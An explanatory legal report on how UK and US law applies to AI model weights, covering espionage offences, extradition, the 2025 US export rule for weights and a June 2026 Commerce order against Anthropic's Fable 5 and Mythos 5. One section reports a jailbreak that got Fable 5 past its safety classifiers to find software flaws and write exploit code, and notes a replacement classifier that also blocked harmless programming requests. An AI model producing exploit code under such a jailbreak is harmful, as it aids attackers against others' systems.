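The 1996 Act covers conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if someone commits an act in the United States in furtherance of the offence. The French researcher is not an American citizen or permanent resident, but American prosecutors would argue that the copying was an act in the United States because it made a computer in Oregon send out the files. They would have a good case whether the researcher was in London or Singapore.

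If Google kept the weights at Waltham Cross instead, and nobody did anything in the United States to help the theft, the 1996 Act would probably not apply to the French researcher, even though Google is American-owned. It would still apply to an American colleague who did the same thing.

| Offence | Copying from Oregon while in London | Copying from Oregon while in Singapore | Maximum prison term |
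|---|---|---|---|
| UK: trade secrets, section 2 | Applies | Applies only if a UK person possesses or controls the weights | 14 years |
| UK: protected information, section 1 | Applies if the weights qualify and the purpose is harmful to the UK | Same test | Life |
| UK: assisting a foreign intelligence service, section 3 | Applies if the help is for activities in the UK, or for activities abroad that harm it | Applies to someone who lives in the UK, if the activities take place in the UK or harm it | 14 years |
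| US: economic espionage | Probably applies, because of the Oregon server | Same | 15 years |
| US: trade secret theft | Probably applies, because of the Oregon server | Same | 10 years |

### Arrest and extradition

Only the British authorities can arrest the researcher in London. Under the National Security Act, police can hold a suspect for up to 14 days before charge if a judge approves the extension. In England and Wales, the Attorney General, who is a member of the government, must consent to a prosecution for any of the three UK offences in the table.

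American prosecutors could charge the researcher before an arrest and then request extradition. Under the UK's Extradition Act 2003, the conduct must generally be a crime in both countries, with a possible sentence of at least a year. Theft for a foreign state should meet this condition because section 2 of the National Security Act creates an equivalent British offence. If Britain brought its own charges first, the extradition case would have to wait until those proceedings ended.

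A British court can also refuse extradition if much of the activity took place in the UK and a trial abroad would not be in the interests of justice. In 2018 the High Court used this rule to block the extradition of Lauri Love, whom American prosecutors accused of hacking US government computers from England. It also found that his poor health would make extradition oppressive. The rule does not protect everyone who acted in Britain. In 2023 Britain extradited Mike Lynch to the United States over alleged fraud in the sale of his British software company, Autonomy, and an American jury acquitted him the following year. A London researcher accused of stealing from an Oregon server could cite Love's case, but might not get the same result.

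In Singapore, local police would have to make the arrest, and either Britain or the United States could request extradition if its arrangements with Singapore covered the offence. The United States has used a suspect's travel this way before. Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, in 2018 and extradited him to the United States, where a jury convicted him over a plot to steal aircraft engine technology. The country that ordered the theft would be very unlikely to hand over its own agent if the researcher went there instead.

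### Prosecutions so far

No prosecution for the trade secrets offence appears to have become public by early December 2026. People have been convicted of other offences under the Act, including for a Russian-backed arson attack in 2024 on a London warehouse that held satellite equipment for Ukraine. In the recent case closest to the technology industry, prosecutors accused a British man in September 2026 of plotting with Russian spies to sabotage a drone factory in England, according to ABC News' *British man charged with aiding Russian spies to sabotage UK drone factory*.

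Prosecutors have used section 3 more readily. CPS's *Two men charged with National Security Act offence* concerns alleged Iran-linked surveillance of targets in the UK, and Counter Terrorism Policing's *Three people charged with offences under the National Security Act* describes three men accused of assisting a foreign intelligence service and of foreign interference. In October, police also charged a member of the Royal Navy with obtaining protected information and preparing to disclose it to benefit a foreign power (Reuters' *UK police charge member of Royal Navy under National Security Act*). Section 1 applies much more easily to state secrets than to a private company's model.

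The lack of public trade secrets cases does not rule out theft from British labs, because a company may not notice a theft or may prefer to dismiss the thief quietly. Hall expects prosecutors to be cautious because a link to a foreign state is difficult to prove. The meaning of "control" over a model stored abroad will remain uncertain until a case reaches court.

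## The 2025 US control on exporting model weights

The laws on stolen secrets do not stop a company from sending its own model abroad, but export controls can. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the only US rule written specifically for model weights, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced unpublished models to any country. It also restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and that part attracted most of the attention.

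The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. More than a year later BIS had still not repealed it.

### What counts as an export

Under the EAR, an export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. If Google sends weights from California to a server in London, it exports them to the UK, even though the same group owns both servers. A researcher in King's Cross who downloads the weights from California also causes an export. If the London office then sends the weights to Google's office in Zurich, that is a reexport, meaning a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. The EAR also covers transfers to a new user within a foreign country, such as Google giving AISI a copy of the weights in London.

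Sending a file abroad does not count as exporting it if the file stays encrypted to an approved standard all the way from sender to recipient. Giving someone the means to decrypt it generally requires the same permission as giving them the file. A lab could therefore keep an encrypted backup in London without exporting the model, but letting staff there open it would generally be subject to the export rules.

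Technology can also pass between people without a file crossing a border. The EAR calls it a release when a foreign person inspects an item and this reveals its technology, or when they learn about the technology through conversation or documents. A release to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export to that person's country. If an engineer in California opens the weights for a French colleague in the same office, US law treats this as an export to France. A release outside the United States to someone from a third country is a deemed reexport.

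Suppose Google has lawfully sent a model to London. A British employee who opens the weights there doesn't trigger a deemed reexport, because the file is already in that employee's country, but an Indian employee who opens them triggers a deemed reexport to India. BIS goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so if the Indian employee had settled permanently in Britain, BIS would probably treat the release as a release to the UK.

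These rules about who can see controlled material apply to technology and source code, but not to ordinary compiled software. BIS classified weights as technology, so it could control which employees saw them as well as where the files went. It placed no new restrictions on people who use a model through an app or programming interface without receiving its weights.

### Classification 4E091

BIS added model weights to its control list under the code 4E091, which classes them as computer technology. The entry covers the weights of any unpublished model trained with at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations.

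For a simple model with N weights, trained on D pieces of data, BIS's method gives about 6ND operations. Running one piece of data through the model takes 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion short pieces of text, would need 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. Later training, such as adapting the model to a particular task, also counts, but collecting and selecting the data does not.

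Developers often train a new model on text generated by an older one, which can produce a capable model with much less computing. BIS limited how far developers could use this method to stay under the threshold. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the new model's total. If the older model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations spent training it.

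BIS chose to count training operations because models generally perform better with more training and developers decide the amount in advance. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because companies had already stored smaller models all over the world and government experts expected the next generation to make dangerous activities considerably easier. BIS accepted that better measures might become available. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models over time.

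The entry excludes published weights, which anyone can download. It also excludes a model that a company makes by training a published one further, if the extra training uses no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever is higher. BIS gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵ in its introduction to the rule, but the entry is the legal text.

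The threshold can also rise, because BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. BIS reasoned that nobody would have a motive to steal a model weaker than one they could download. A Chinese developer could therefore loosen the American control by publishing a strong enough model.

### The exception for companies in the UK

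BIS put the UK on a list of 18 favoured allies and partners, which also included Canada, France, Germany and Japan. Sending weights to London still required a licence, unless the company could use an exception for those with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States or one of the 18. DeepMind Technologies would have qualified, since it is British and its ultimate parent, Alphabet, is American.

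The exception depended more on where the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered than on where the weights were sent. Switzerland was not on the list, but Google could have sent weights to its own Zurich office under the same conditions. A Swiss university would have needed a licence, and BIS would have started from a presumption of refusal. A company with its ultimate parent in Beijing could not have used the exception for its London office.

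To use the exception, a company had to store the weights in a facility that met a set of security conditions, and it had to comply by 15 January 2026. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an unofficial copy of the regulation, reproduces the conditions in full. The data centre had to meet the standards that the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server area could not have windows. The site needed either a guard patrol around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response.

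The company had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used. It also had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface to the weights. If someone could extract the whole model through an interface within six months, the company had to restrict that interface to a narrow set of functions. For a two-terabyte model, the six-month threshold is about 127 kilobytes a second, far slower than a home broadband connection. Many internal research tools would probably have needed changes.

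The company also had to have a plan to vet everyone with access to the data centre "or corresponding systems", which might include a researcher logging in from King's Cross. It could not give unescorted access to the data centre to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another country under a US arms embargo. People who had worked for companies based in those countries needed extra checks, and both rules applied regardless of nationality.

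If BIS had enforced the rule, a US agency would have set a binding security standard for the most advanced weights stored in London, which neither NPSA nor the NCSC can do. Google could have avoided the standard by keeping the weights in Oregon and letting London researchers work on them remotely.

BIS also exempted most foreign staff. The licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports to "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the United States or the 18 favoured places. Under the EAR, this term broadly covers people employed for at least a year and contractors in a similar long-term position. The Indian employee in King's Cross would have qualified, and a Chinese colleague would have too, based on the wording. An Indian academic visiting for three months would probably have needed a licence. An Iranian employee might also have needed one, because BIS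 placed 4E091 under a separate anti-terrorism control for Iran, North Korea and Syria, and the exemption did not cover that control.

### Models trained outside the United States

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some items made abroad with American technology or equipment. BIS wrote a new version of the rule for model weights, which treated a computer cluster as the plant that produces a model, and the chips and servers as major components of that plant. If those components were controlled types subject to the EAR, any 4E091 weights the cluster produced were also subject to the EAR, wherever the cluster was located.

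The EAR covers the advanced chips that Nvidia and other American companies design, even when a factory in Taiwan makes them. If Google had trained a model on these chips at Waltham Cross, with an entirely British team, and never sent the weights to America, the United States would still have controlled the weights. It would also have controlled the weights of a model that a British start-up with no American shareholders trained on rented Nvidia chips in Britain. The start-up could not have avoided the control by finishing the training on uncontrolled chips.

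A model subject to the EAR did not always need an export licence. The start-up could have sent its model to a French company under the exception, if the French company's storage met the security conditions. To send it to an Indian company, it would have needed a licence from BIS, which would normally have refused. The US was claiming very broad authority over British work, whoever owned the start-up. BIS only had to trace the chips, so it did not have to decide whether a model designed jointly in London and California was American.

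### The case for and against the control

BIS mainly argued that a single leak could be irreversible, because copies of the weights can be sent anywhere instantly. A terrorist group that obtained an advanced model could keep the model's full abilities permanently.

Weights are also harder to replace than a model's design, which is often public or possible to work out. The United States already restricts China's access to the chips needed for training, and that restriction would achieve much less if China could obtain the finished models. BIS made the licence requirement worldwide because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in other countries to buy controlled chips. It also hoped that if models spread gradually, there would be time to study the risks of each new generation.

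The control was less useful against spies, who would steal weights without seeking a licence. BIS believed that developers already guarded their most advanced weights closely, so few companies were likely to give them to someone they did not know. The extra protection would have come mainly from the security conditions attached to the exception. Those conditions applied only to copies stored abroad, so a company could keep badly protected weights in the United States without breaking the rule.

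Most of the public criticism concerned chips. Nvidia objected to the rule's complexity and its effect on American sales. The European Commission objected to the list of favoured countries, which included only ten of the EU's 27 members. The same list applied to weights, so a London lab could have sent a model to a company in France under the exception but would have needed a licence to send it to one in Poland.

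Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes the conditions attached to the rule's exceptions as complex and onerous. That criticism applies less to weights in London than to chips in Poland or India. Google could have avoided nearly all licence applications by using the exception and the exemption for employees. It would mainly have had to change its data centres and complete the yearly assessment.

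Commerce, under its new leadership, called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and argued that dropping them would keep the United States ahead in AI. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, still wanted to keep American technology from adversaries while sharing it with trusted countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The two administrations disagreed mostly about how many countries to trust and how much work to impose on companies.

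Withdrawing the rule had a drawback even by the new administration's standards. BIS had used 4E091 to warn cloud companies against training advanced models for customers based outside the favoured countries, because the customer might then take the weights abroad without a licence. The National Law Review argued that the withdrawal appeared to reopen a loophole that let Chinese companies train models on rented American computers.

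### The withdrawal without a repeal

Commerce announced its decision in two slightly different versions of one press release. It wrote in the PDF, dated 12 May 2025, that it had "initiated" a rescission of the rule, and on the web page, released the next day, that it had "announced" one. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the office that audits the federal government for Congress, compares the two. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

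An agency cannot repeal a regulation just by announcing it in a press release. Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that it had only started the process of repealing the rule, which would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until that process was finished. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) lists the rulemaking in the Federal Register's online record as "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", but this title describes a planned repeal, not a completed one.

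GAO decided on 12 May 2026 that the blanket refusal to enforce the 2025 rule was a rule too, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. GAO cannot force BIS to resume enforcement, but the law firm Pillsbury concluded from the decision that the 2025 rule remained legally in effect and that there was no valid exemption from it.

Commerce has struggled to produce a replacement. In September 2025 it was still planning a new framework for sharing AI technology with "trusted U.S. partners", which it had hoped to issue in August, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). On 26 February 2026 it sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review. The rule would apparently have rescinded parts of the 2025 framework, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws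 AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Commerce withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason, Freifeld reported in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026).

In July 2026, BIS was still working on an AI export control plan to issue that year (MLex, *US Commerce hints at copper inclusions process, AI export control plan*, 2026). The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found in the middle of the year that BIS had neither formally rescinded the 2025 rule nor started to enforce it. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows that the exception for 4E091 weights was still in the Code of Federal Regulations on 7 August 2026. Unless BIS has since repealed it, the weights control is still law in December 2026. No replacement appears to be in force.

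### What US export law requires in December 2026

A London lab runs little immediate risk if it ignores 4E091, because BIS has publicly told its officials not to enforce it. But BIS could reverse that instruction, and the government normally has five years to bring a case over a past breach. A company facing such a case would argue that it had relied on the announcement. The table covers models above the threshold where BIS has not sent the company a separate order.

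| Transfer | 2025 rule as written | In practice, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google sends weights from California to its London company | Export to the UK; no licence if the storage meets the security conditions | No licence |
| A British employee opens that copy in London | No deemed reexport, so no licence | No licence |
| An Indian permanent employee opens that copy in London | Deemed reexport to India, but exempt from the licence requirement | No licence |
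| A London company sends an Indian company a model trained in Britain on controlled chips | Reexport; licence needed, and BIS would normally refuse | No licence under the weights control |

Other parts of the EAR still apply. Unpublished weights from the United States come under the regulations even if no specific entry on the control list covers them. Companies can send such weights to most countries without a licence, but usually need one to send them to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, or to organisations on BIS's Entity List of restricted recipients.

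Whether an export needs a licence can also depend on how the recipient will use the item. A London office would need a licence to pass American weights to a customer if it knew that the customer would use them to develop chemical or biological weapons, or for certain nuclear or missile work. Similar rules cover military intelligence users in China, Russia and several other countries. An older entry on the control list, 4E001, covers technology for developing software that breaks into computers. It might cover a model built specifically for that purpose, but BIS does not appear to have applied it to the weights of a general-purpose model.

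BIS's older chip controls also remain in force. According to Baker McKenzie, BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operates. That rule would cover a Chinese-owned lab in London, but it does not cover Google DeepMind.

Another set of controls restricts what US persons do, even when no American product or technology is involved. US persons are American citizens, permanent residents and protected refugees anywhere in the world, organisations formed under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. They generally need a licence to support weapons of mass destruction programmes or the military intelligence services of China and certain other countries. These rules apply to an American researcher in King's Cross. Google LLC is a US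 person, but DeepMind Technologies is not because it is an English company.

These personal restrictions matter most for models trained in Britain. As long as BIS does not apply the foreign direct product rule to weights, such a model may be outside the EAR unless it contains more than a minimum share of controlled American technology. An American on the team would still need a licence to help a Chinese military intelligence agency use it. For American technology that no published control covers, BIS can require a licence by writing to a single company, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

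## The June 2026 US order against Anthropic's models

BIS can control an export by writing to one company, naming the item and the transfers BIS is worried about. The company then needs a licence for those transfers. Lawyers call this an is-informed letter, because the company "is informed" of a requirement that its competitors do not have.

The Commerce Department has fairly regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, and public restrictions often follow. In August 2022, for example, BIS wrote to Nvidia about its most advanced AI chips about six weeks before publishing general controls on them. The letters are confidential. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that they also need no formal approval from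 the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). A company has few ways to challenge a letter in court, because Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the ordinary law on suing agencies. It can still argue that BIS exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution.

The letter Anthropic received on 12 June 2026 covered every foreign person, whereas a typical letter covers only certain products and buyers.

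### The launch and the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers checked its conversations and blocked requests that might help a hacker.

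The US government and AISI tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the US government had also approved the release.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. It made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the result a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the flaws minor. It later reported that older and weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the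 same exploit code. If those tests are right, this jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, although somebody might still have found a better one.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, reexport or transfer within a country of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces the sentence from a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

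The letter left Americans free to use the models. But Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply and could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, inside and outside the United States, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

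### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic's technical staff met the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had asked the government to lift the order.

Lutnick partly did so on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for more than 100 named American companies, agencies and other institutions, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He did not mention Fable 5, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances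 changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

Reports differ on whether users then had to prove their nationality. According to Corsummit (2026), Fable 5 returned on 18 June with nationality-based restrictions and identity checks for some users. The date is wrong, because four members of Congress were still complaining about the model's "continued unavailability" that day. Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return on 1 July "to users globally", and mentioned no nationality checks among the changes it had made. Lutnick's statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration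 lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, also removed the licence requirement for deemed exports and deemed reexports. After that, the order no longer required Anthropic to find out which users were foreign.

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also kept consulting officials about which foreign partners should get Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence to share the model with them.

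### Whether a model is "technology"

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on section 744.22 of the EAR, which deals with foreign military intelligence, and 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that deals with emerging technology. Both provisions apply only to items that export law covers, so Commerce first has to show that it covers AI models.

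The US government's natural argument is that a model is "technology", which the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define broadly as information required to develop, produce or use something else. The drawings for a jet engine, for example, are technology. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that model weights are the clearest fit for this definition.

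Lutnick restricted the models, not just their weights, and Mayer Brown believes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. He also didn't identify the item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was technology *for*. One possible answer was in 4E091, BIS's unenforced 2025 entry for weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats that option as closed because the Trump administration had rescinded the rule, but BIS had not completed the repeal and could have resumed enforcement. Enforcing the rule would have been a much weaker measure than Lutnick's order, because it exempted most foreign staff and placed no new limits on remote users.

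Rozenshtein suggests a different argument. If a model explains how to break into a particular network, its answer may itself be information required to use hacking tools, and so may count as technology. Such an answer clearly reaches the customer. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models, not their answers, and that an answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it. The argument would also support a far narrower order that required Anthropic to block hacking advice and restricted nothing else.

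Anthropic might have tried to use an exception for software already widely available to the public. That argument would probably have failed for the weights, because the hundreds of millions of people who could use Fable 5 could not download them.

### Whether using a model releases it

When a customer in London asks Claude a question, the text goes to a data centre, where the model generates a reply that is sent back. The customer never sees the model's weights, design or source code. To call this an export, Commerce has to treat the conversation as a release of the model's technology.

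BIS's earlier guidance goes against the order. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release its technology, and neither does potential access to that technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that letting a foreign customer use software on a remote server was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on BIS's website when Mayer Brown wrote about the order, and cloud companies have built their businesses around them.

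The government's best reply is probably that access to a model gradually gives away its technology through distillation, which means training a new model on the existing one's answers to copy some of its abilities. Anthropic has itself accused foreign developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, of doing this to Claude.

The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering compiled software, the form of a program that a computer runs. With a lot of effort, a skilled engineer can recover something like the source code, yet the deemed export rule does not cover compiled programs. That is a serious problem for the government, because the recipient of a compiled program at least has a copy of it, while Claude's customers have no copy of the model. Distillation also takes an enormous number of questions, but the order applied from a customer's first question.

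Commerce has not published a legal explanation of why a chatbot's reply counts as an export, and it did not respond when Reuters asked about its authority. Kessler told the House committee in July that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation carries out such assessments. These statements explain why officials wanted to restrict the models, but they do not address the legal question.

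### A worldwide ban for a risk in certain countries

Section 744.22 lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick cited that risk in his letter. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the claim some factual basis.

The firm objects to the scope of the order, which treated a hospital in Leeds the same way as a Russian intelligence agency. The firm knows of no earlier case in which this kind of risk led to a licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country and purpose.

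The government can argue from the section's text, which covers the risk of *diversion*. A company in a friendly country can pass an item on, and an online customer who claims to be in London may be working for someone in Beijing. American officials had already worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. The argument has some force for anonymous customers, but it would apply to nearly any valuable product, and the section's list of countries would then hardly limit BIS. It is weaker still for a Canadian researcher at Anthropic's headquarters, whose identity and work the company knows.

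### The emerging technology power

Under 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), Commerce can place controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including interim controls while it prepares permanent ones. As an example of an interim control, Congress listed a letter informing someone that they need a licence. Lutnick therefore had a sound legal basis for using a letter.

Lutnick's case for using the power on these models was weaker. The power covers technologies that the government has already identified through a process involving several departments and a public comment period. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, why he thought he could skip it. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked for the evidence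 behind the military intelligence finding and asked whether other developers had received similar orders.

Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and testified that none was required. That position is reasonable for a letter under section 744.22, but it does not really address the emerging technology statute, which has its own procedure. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

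Sanctions law is another possible basis for such an order. The Treasury already uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which reaches further than the EAR in some respects, to ban the supply of certain cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred using the Act to restrict "informational materials", and a model's written answers may well qualify. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that this basis would be even weaker than the one Lutnick chose.

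### Staff who handle the weights

The order has a much stronger legal basis for employees who work with the weights than for customers. Showing the weights to a French engineer in San Francisco is a deemed export, and sending them to London is an ordinary export. Neither depends on treating a conversation with Claude as a release.

Most employees don't handle model weights. A salesperson who asks Claude to summarise a contract learns no more about Claude's design than a customer would, so the government's argument is as doubtful for the salesperson as it is for the customer. Researchers are harder to classify. Those who read the training code or examine the model's internal calculations learn how it works, but those who only score its answers may not.

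The objections to the order's worldwide scope and missing procedure still apply even for weights. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein pointed out that excluding foreign researchers could also keep out some of the people needed to fix the jailbreak. Eleven days later, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5.

### The lawsuit and the remote access bill

A court might have settled some of this. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. The company, which had built its platform on Fable 5, asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that it argued Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. The company also argued that a model and its answers were informational materials.

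Legion dropped the case after access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the suit had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court did not rule on that question, so Commerce can make the same legal claim again.

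Congress could settle the remote access dispute by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items under the 2018 Act. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*, and does not appear to have become law since.

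Critics of the order treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today, because the House would not otherwise have needed to pass it. The point is fair but not decisive, because legislators sometimes write down a power that an agency already has, and courts are wary of interpreting an old law through a bill that has not passed. BIS's three opinions are better evidence. If the bill became law, it would largely remove the main objection to controlling foreign customers, including people in London who use models on American servers.

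### What happened in London

The order covered any of Anthropic's 200 or more London staff who were not American citizens, permanent residents or protected refugees, regardless of their right to live and work in Britain. Anthropic has not published how many of them lost access, which projects stopped, or whether their American colleagues could keep working on the models internally. Officially, the affected staff could use Mythos 5 again after two weeks and Fable 5 after 18 days.

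The journalist Alys Key observed in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that Anthropic's new office in King's Cross was no protection against an order that favoured Americans. She also suggested that American companies might find it less worthwhile to hire in London. That could happen if such orders became frequent, but the exemption for foreign staff makes it less likely.

Downing Street spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to restore British access, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. That claim rests on one anonymous source, though later events fit it. The organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June were all American, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos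 sends mixed signals* (2026) notes, and Britain got access back only when everyone did.

In the House of Lords on 16 June, a minister said the government was in touch with Washington but would not comment on American export decisions. One peer wanted AISI to have a legal power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models, and another wanted public money for a British model. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister defended the existing approach, in which each industry's regulators deal with AI. Nobody in the debate suggested that Britain could legally require Anthropic to switch the models back on.

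Oxford researchers later cited the episode in evidence to Parliament. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* presents secure access to advanced AI as a matter of national resilience. The researchers are mainly concerned with Britain as a customer. The staff provisions matter more for the London labs because they could stop researchers from working on their own company's model.

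### Whether the same letter would bind Google DeepMind

BIS would probably address such a letter to Google LLC, the American company that signed the 2025 memorandum with the UK. Google LLC would have to obey it in every country, and a wilful breach of US export law can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. BIS could also write to DeepMind Technologies, since the EAR cover foreign companies that reexport American items. BIS would find it harder to enforce a penalty against a British company, but it would have little need to, because Google LLC could close the London accounts.

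The letter could not cover everything the lab makes, because section 744.22 lets BIS require a licence only for items already subject to the EAR. The strength of the American claim would therefore depend on where the weights were and how staff used them.

| What happens after the letter | Strength of the US claim |
|---|---|
| A researcher in London downloads the weights from Oregon | Strong, because this is an export to the UK, even if the researcher is American |
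| A British researcher visiting California opens the weights there | Strong, because this is a deemed export to the UK |
| A British researcher in London tests the model on a server in Oregon and sees only its answers | Doubtful, because this is the disputed remote access |
| An Indian researcher opens American weights that are already stored in London | Fairly strong, because this is a deemed reexport to India |
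| A British colleague opens the same copy | Doubtful, because there is no deemed reexport to a person's own country, and the company holding the weights has not changed |
| Google sends Zurich a model that it trained in Britain and never stored in the United States | Weak, unless the model contains enough controlled American technology or BIS revives its 2025 rule on models trained with American chips |

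Suppose a team in King's Cross designs a new version of Gemini and writes most of the training code, a team in California prepares the data, and Google trains the model in Oregon. The finished weights in Oregon are subject to the EAR, even if British researchers had most of the ideas. Google would need a licence to send a copy of the model to the London team that designed it.

Code that the London team wrote on British computers does not become American just because Google later used it in Oregon. But both teams edit the same files every day, and after a few months nobody could easily separate the British parts from the American ones, so Google's lawyers would probably tell the company to treat the whole project as subject to the EAR.

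Moving the training to Waltham Cross would weaken the American claim. A foreign-made item generally comes under the EAR if controlled American content makes up more than a quarter of its value, or more than a tenth for some embargoed countries. It is unclear how anyone would calculate this for an AI model. The separate US rules on helping foreign military intelligence would still bind Google LLC and its American employees, but would not stop a British researcher in London from working on the model.

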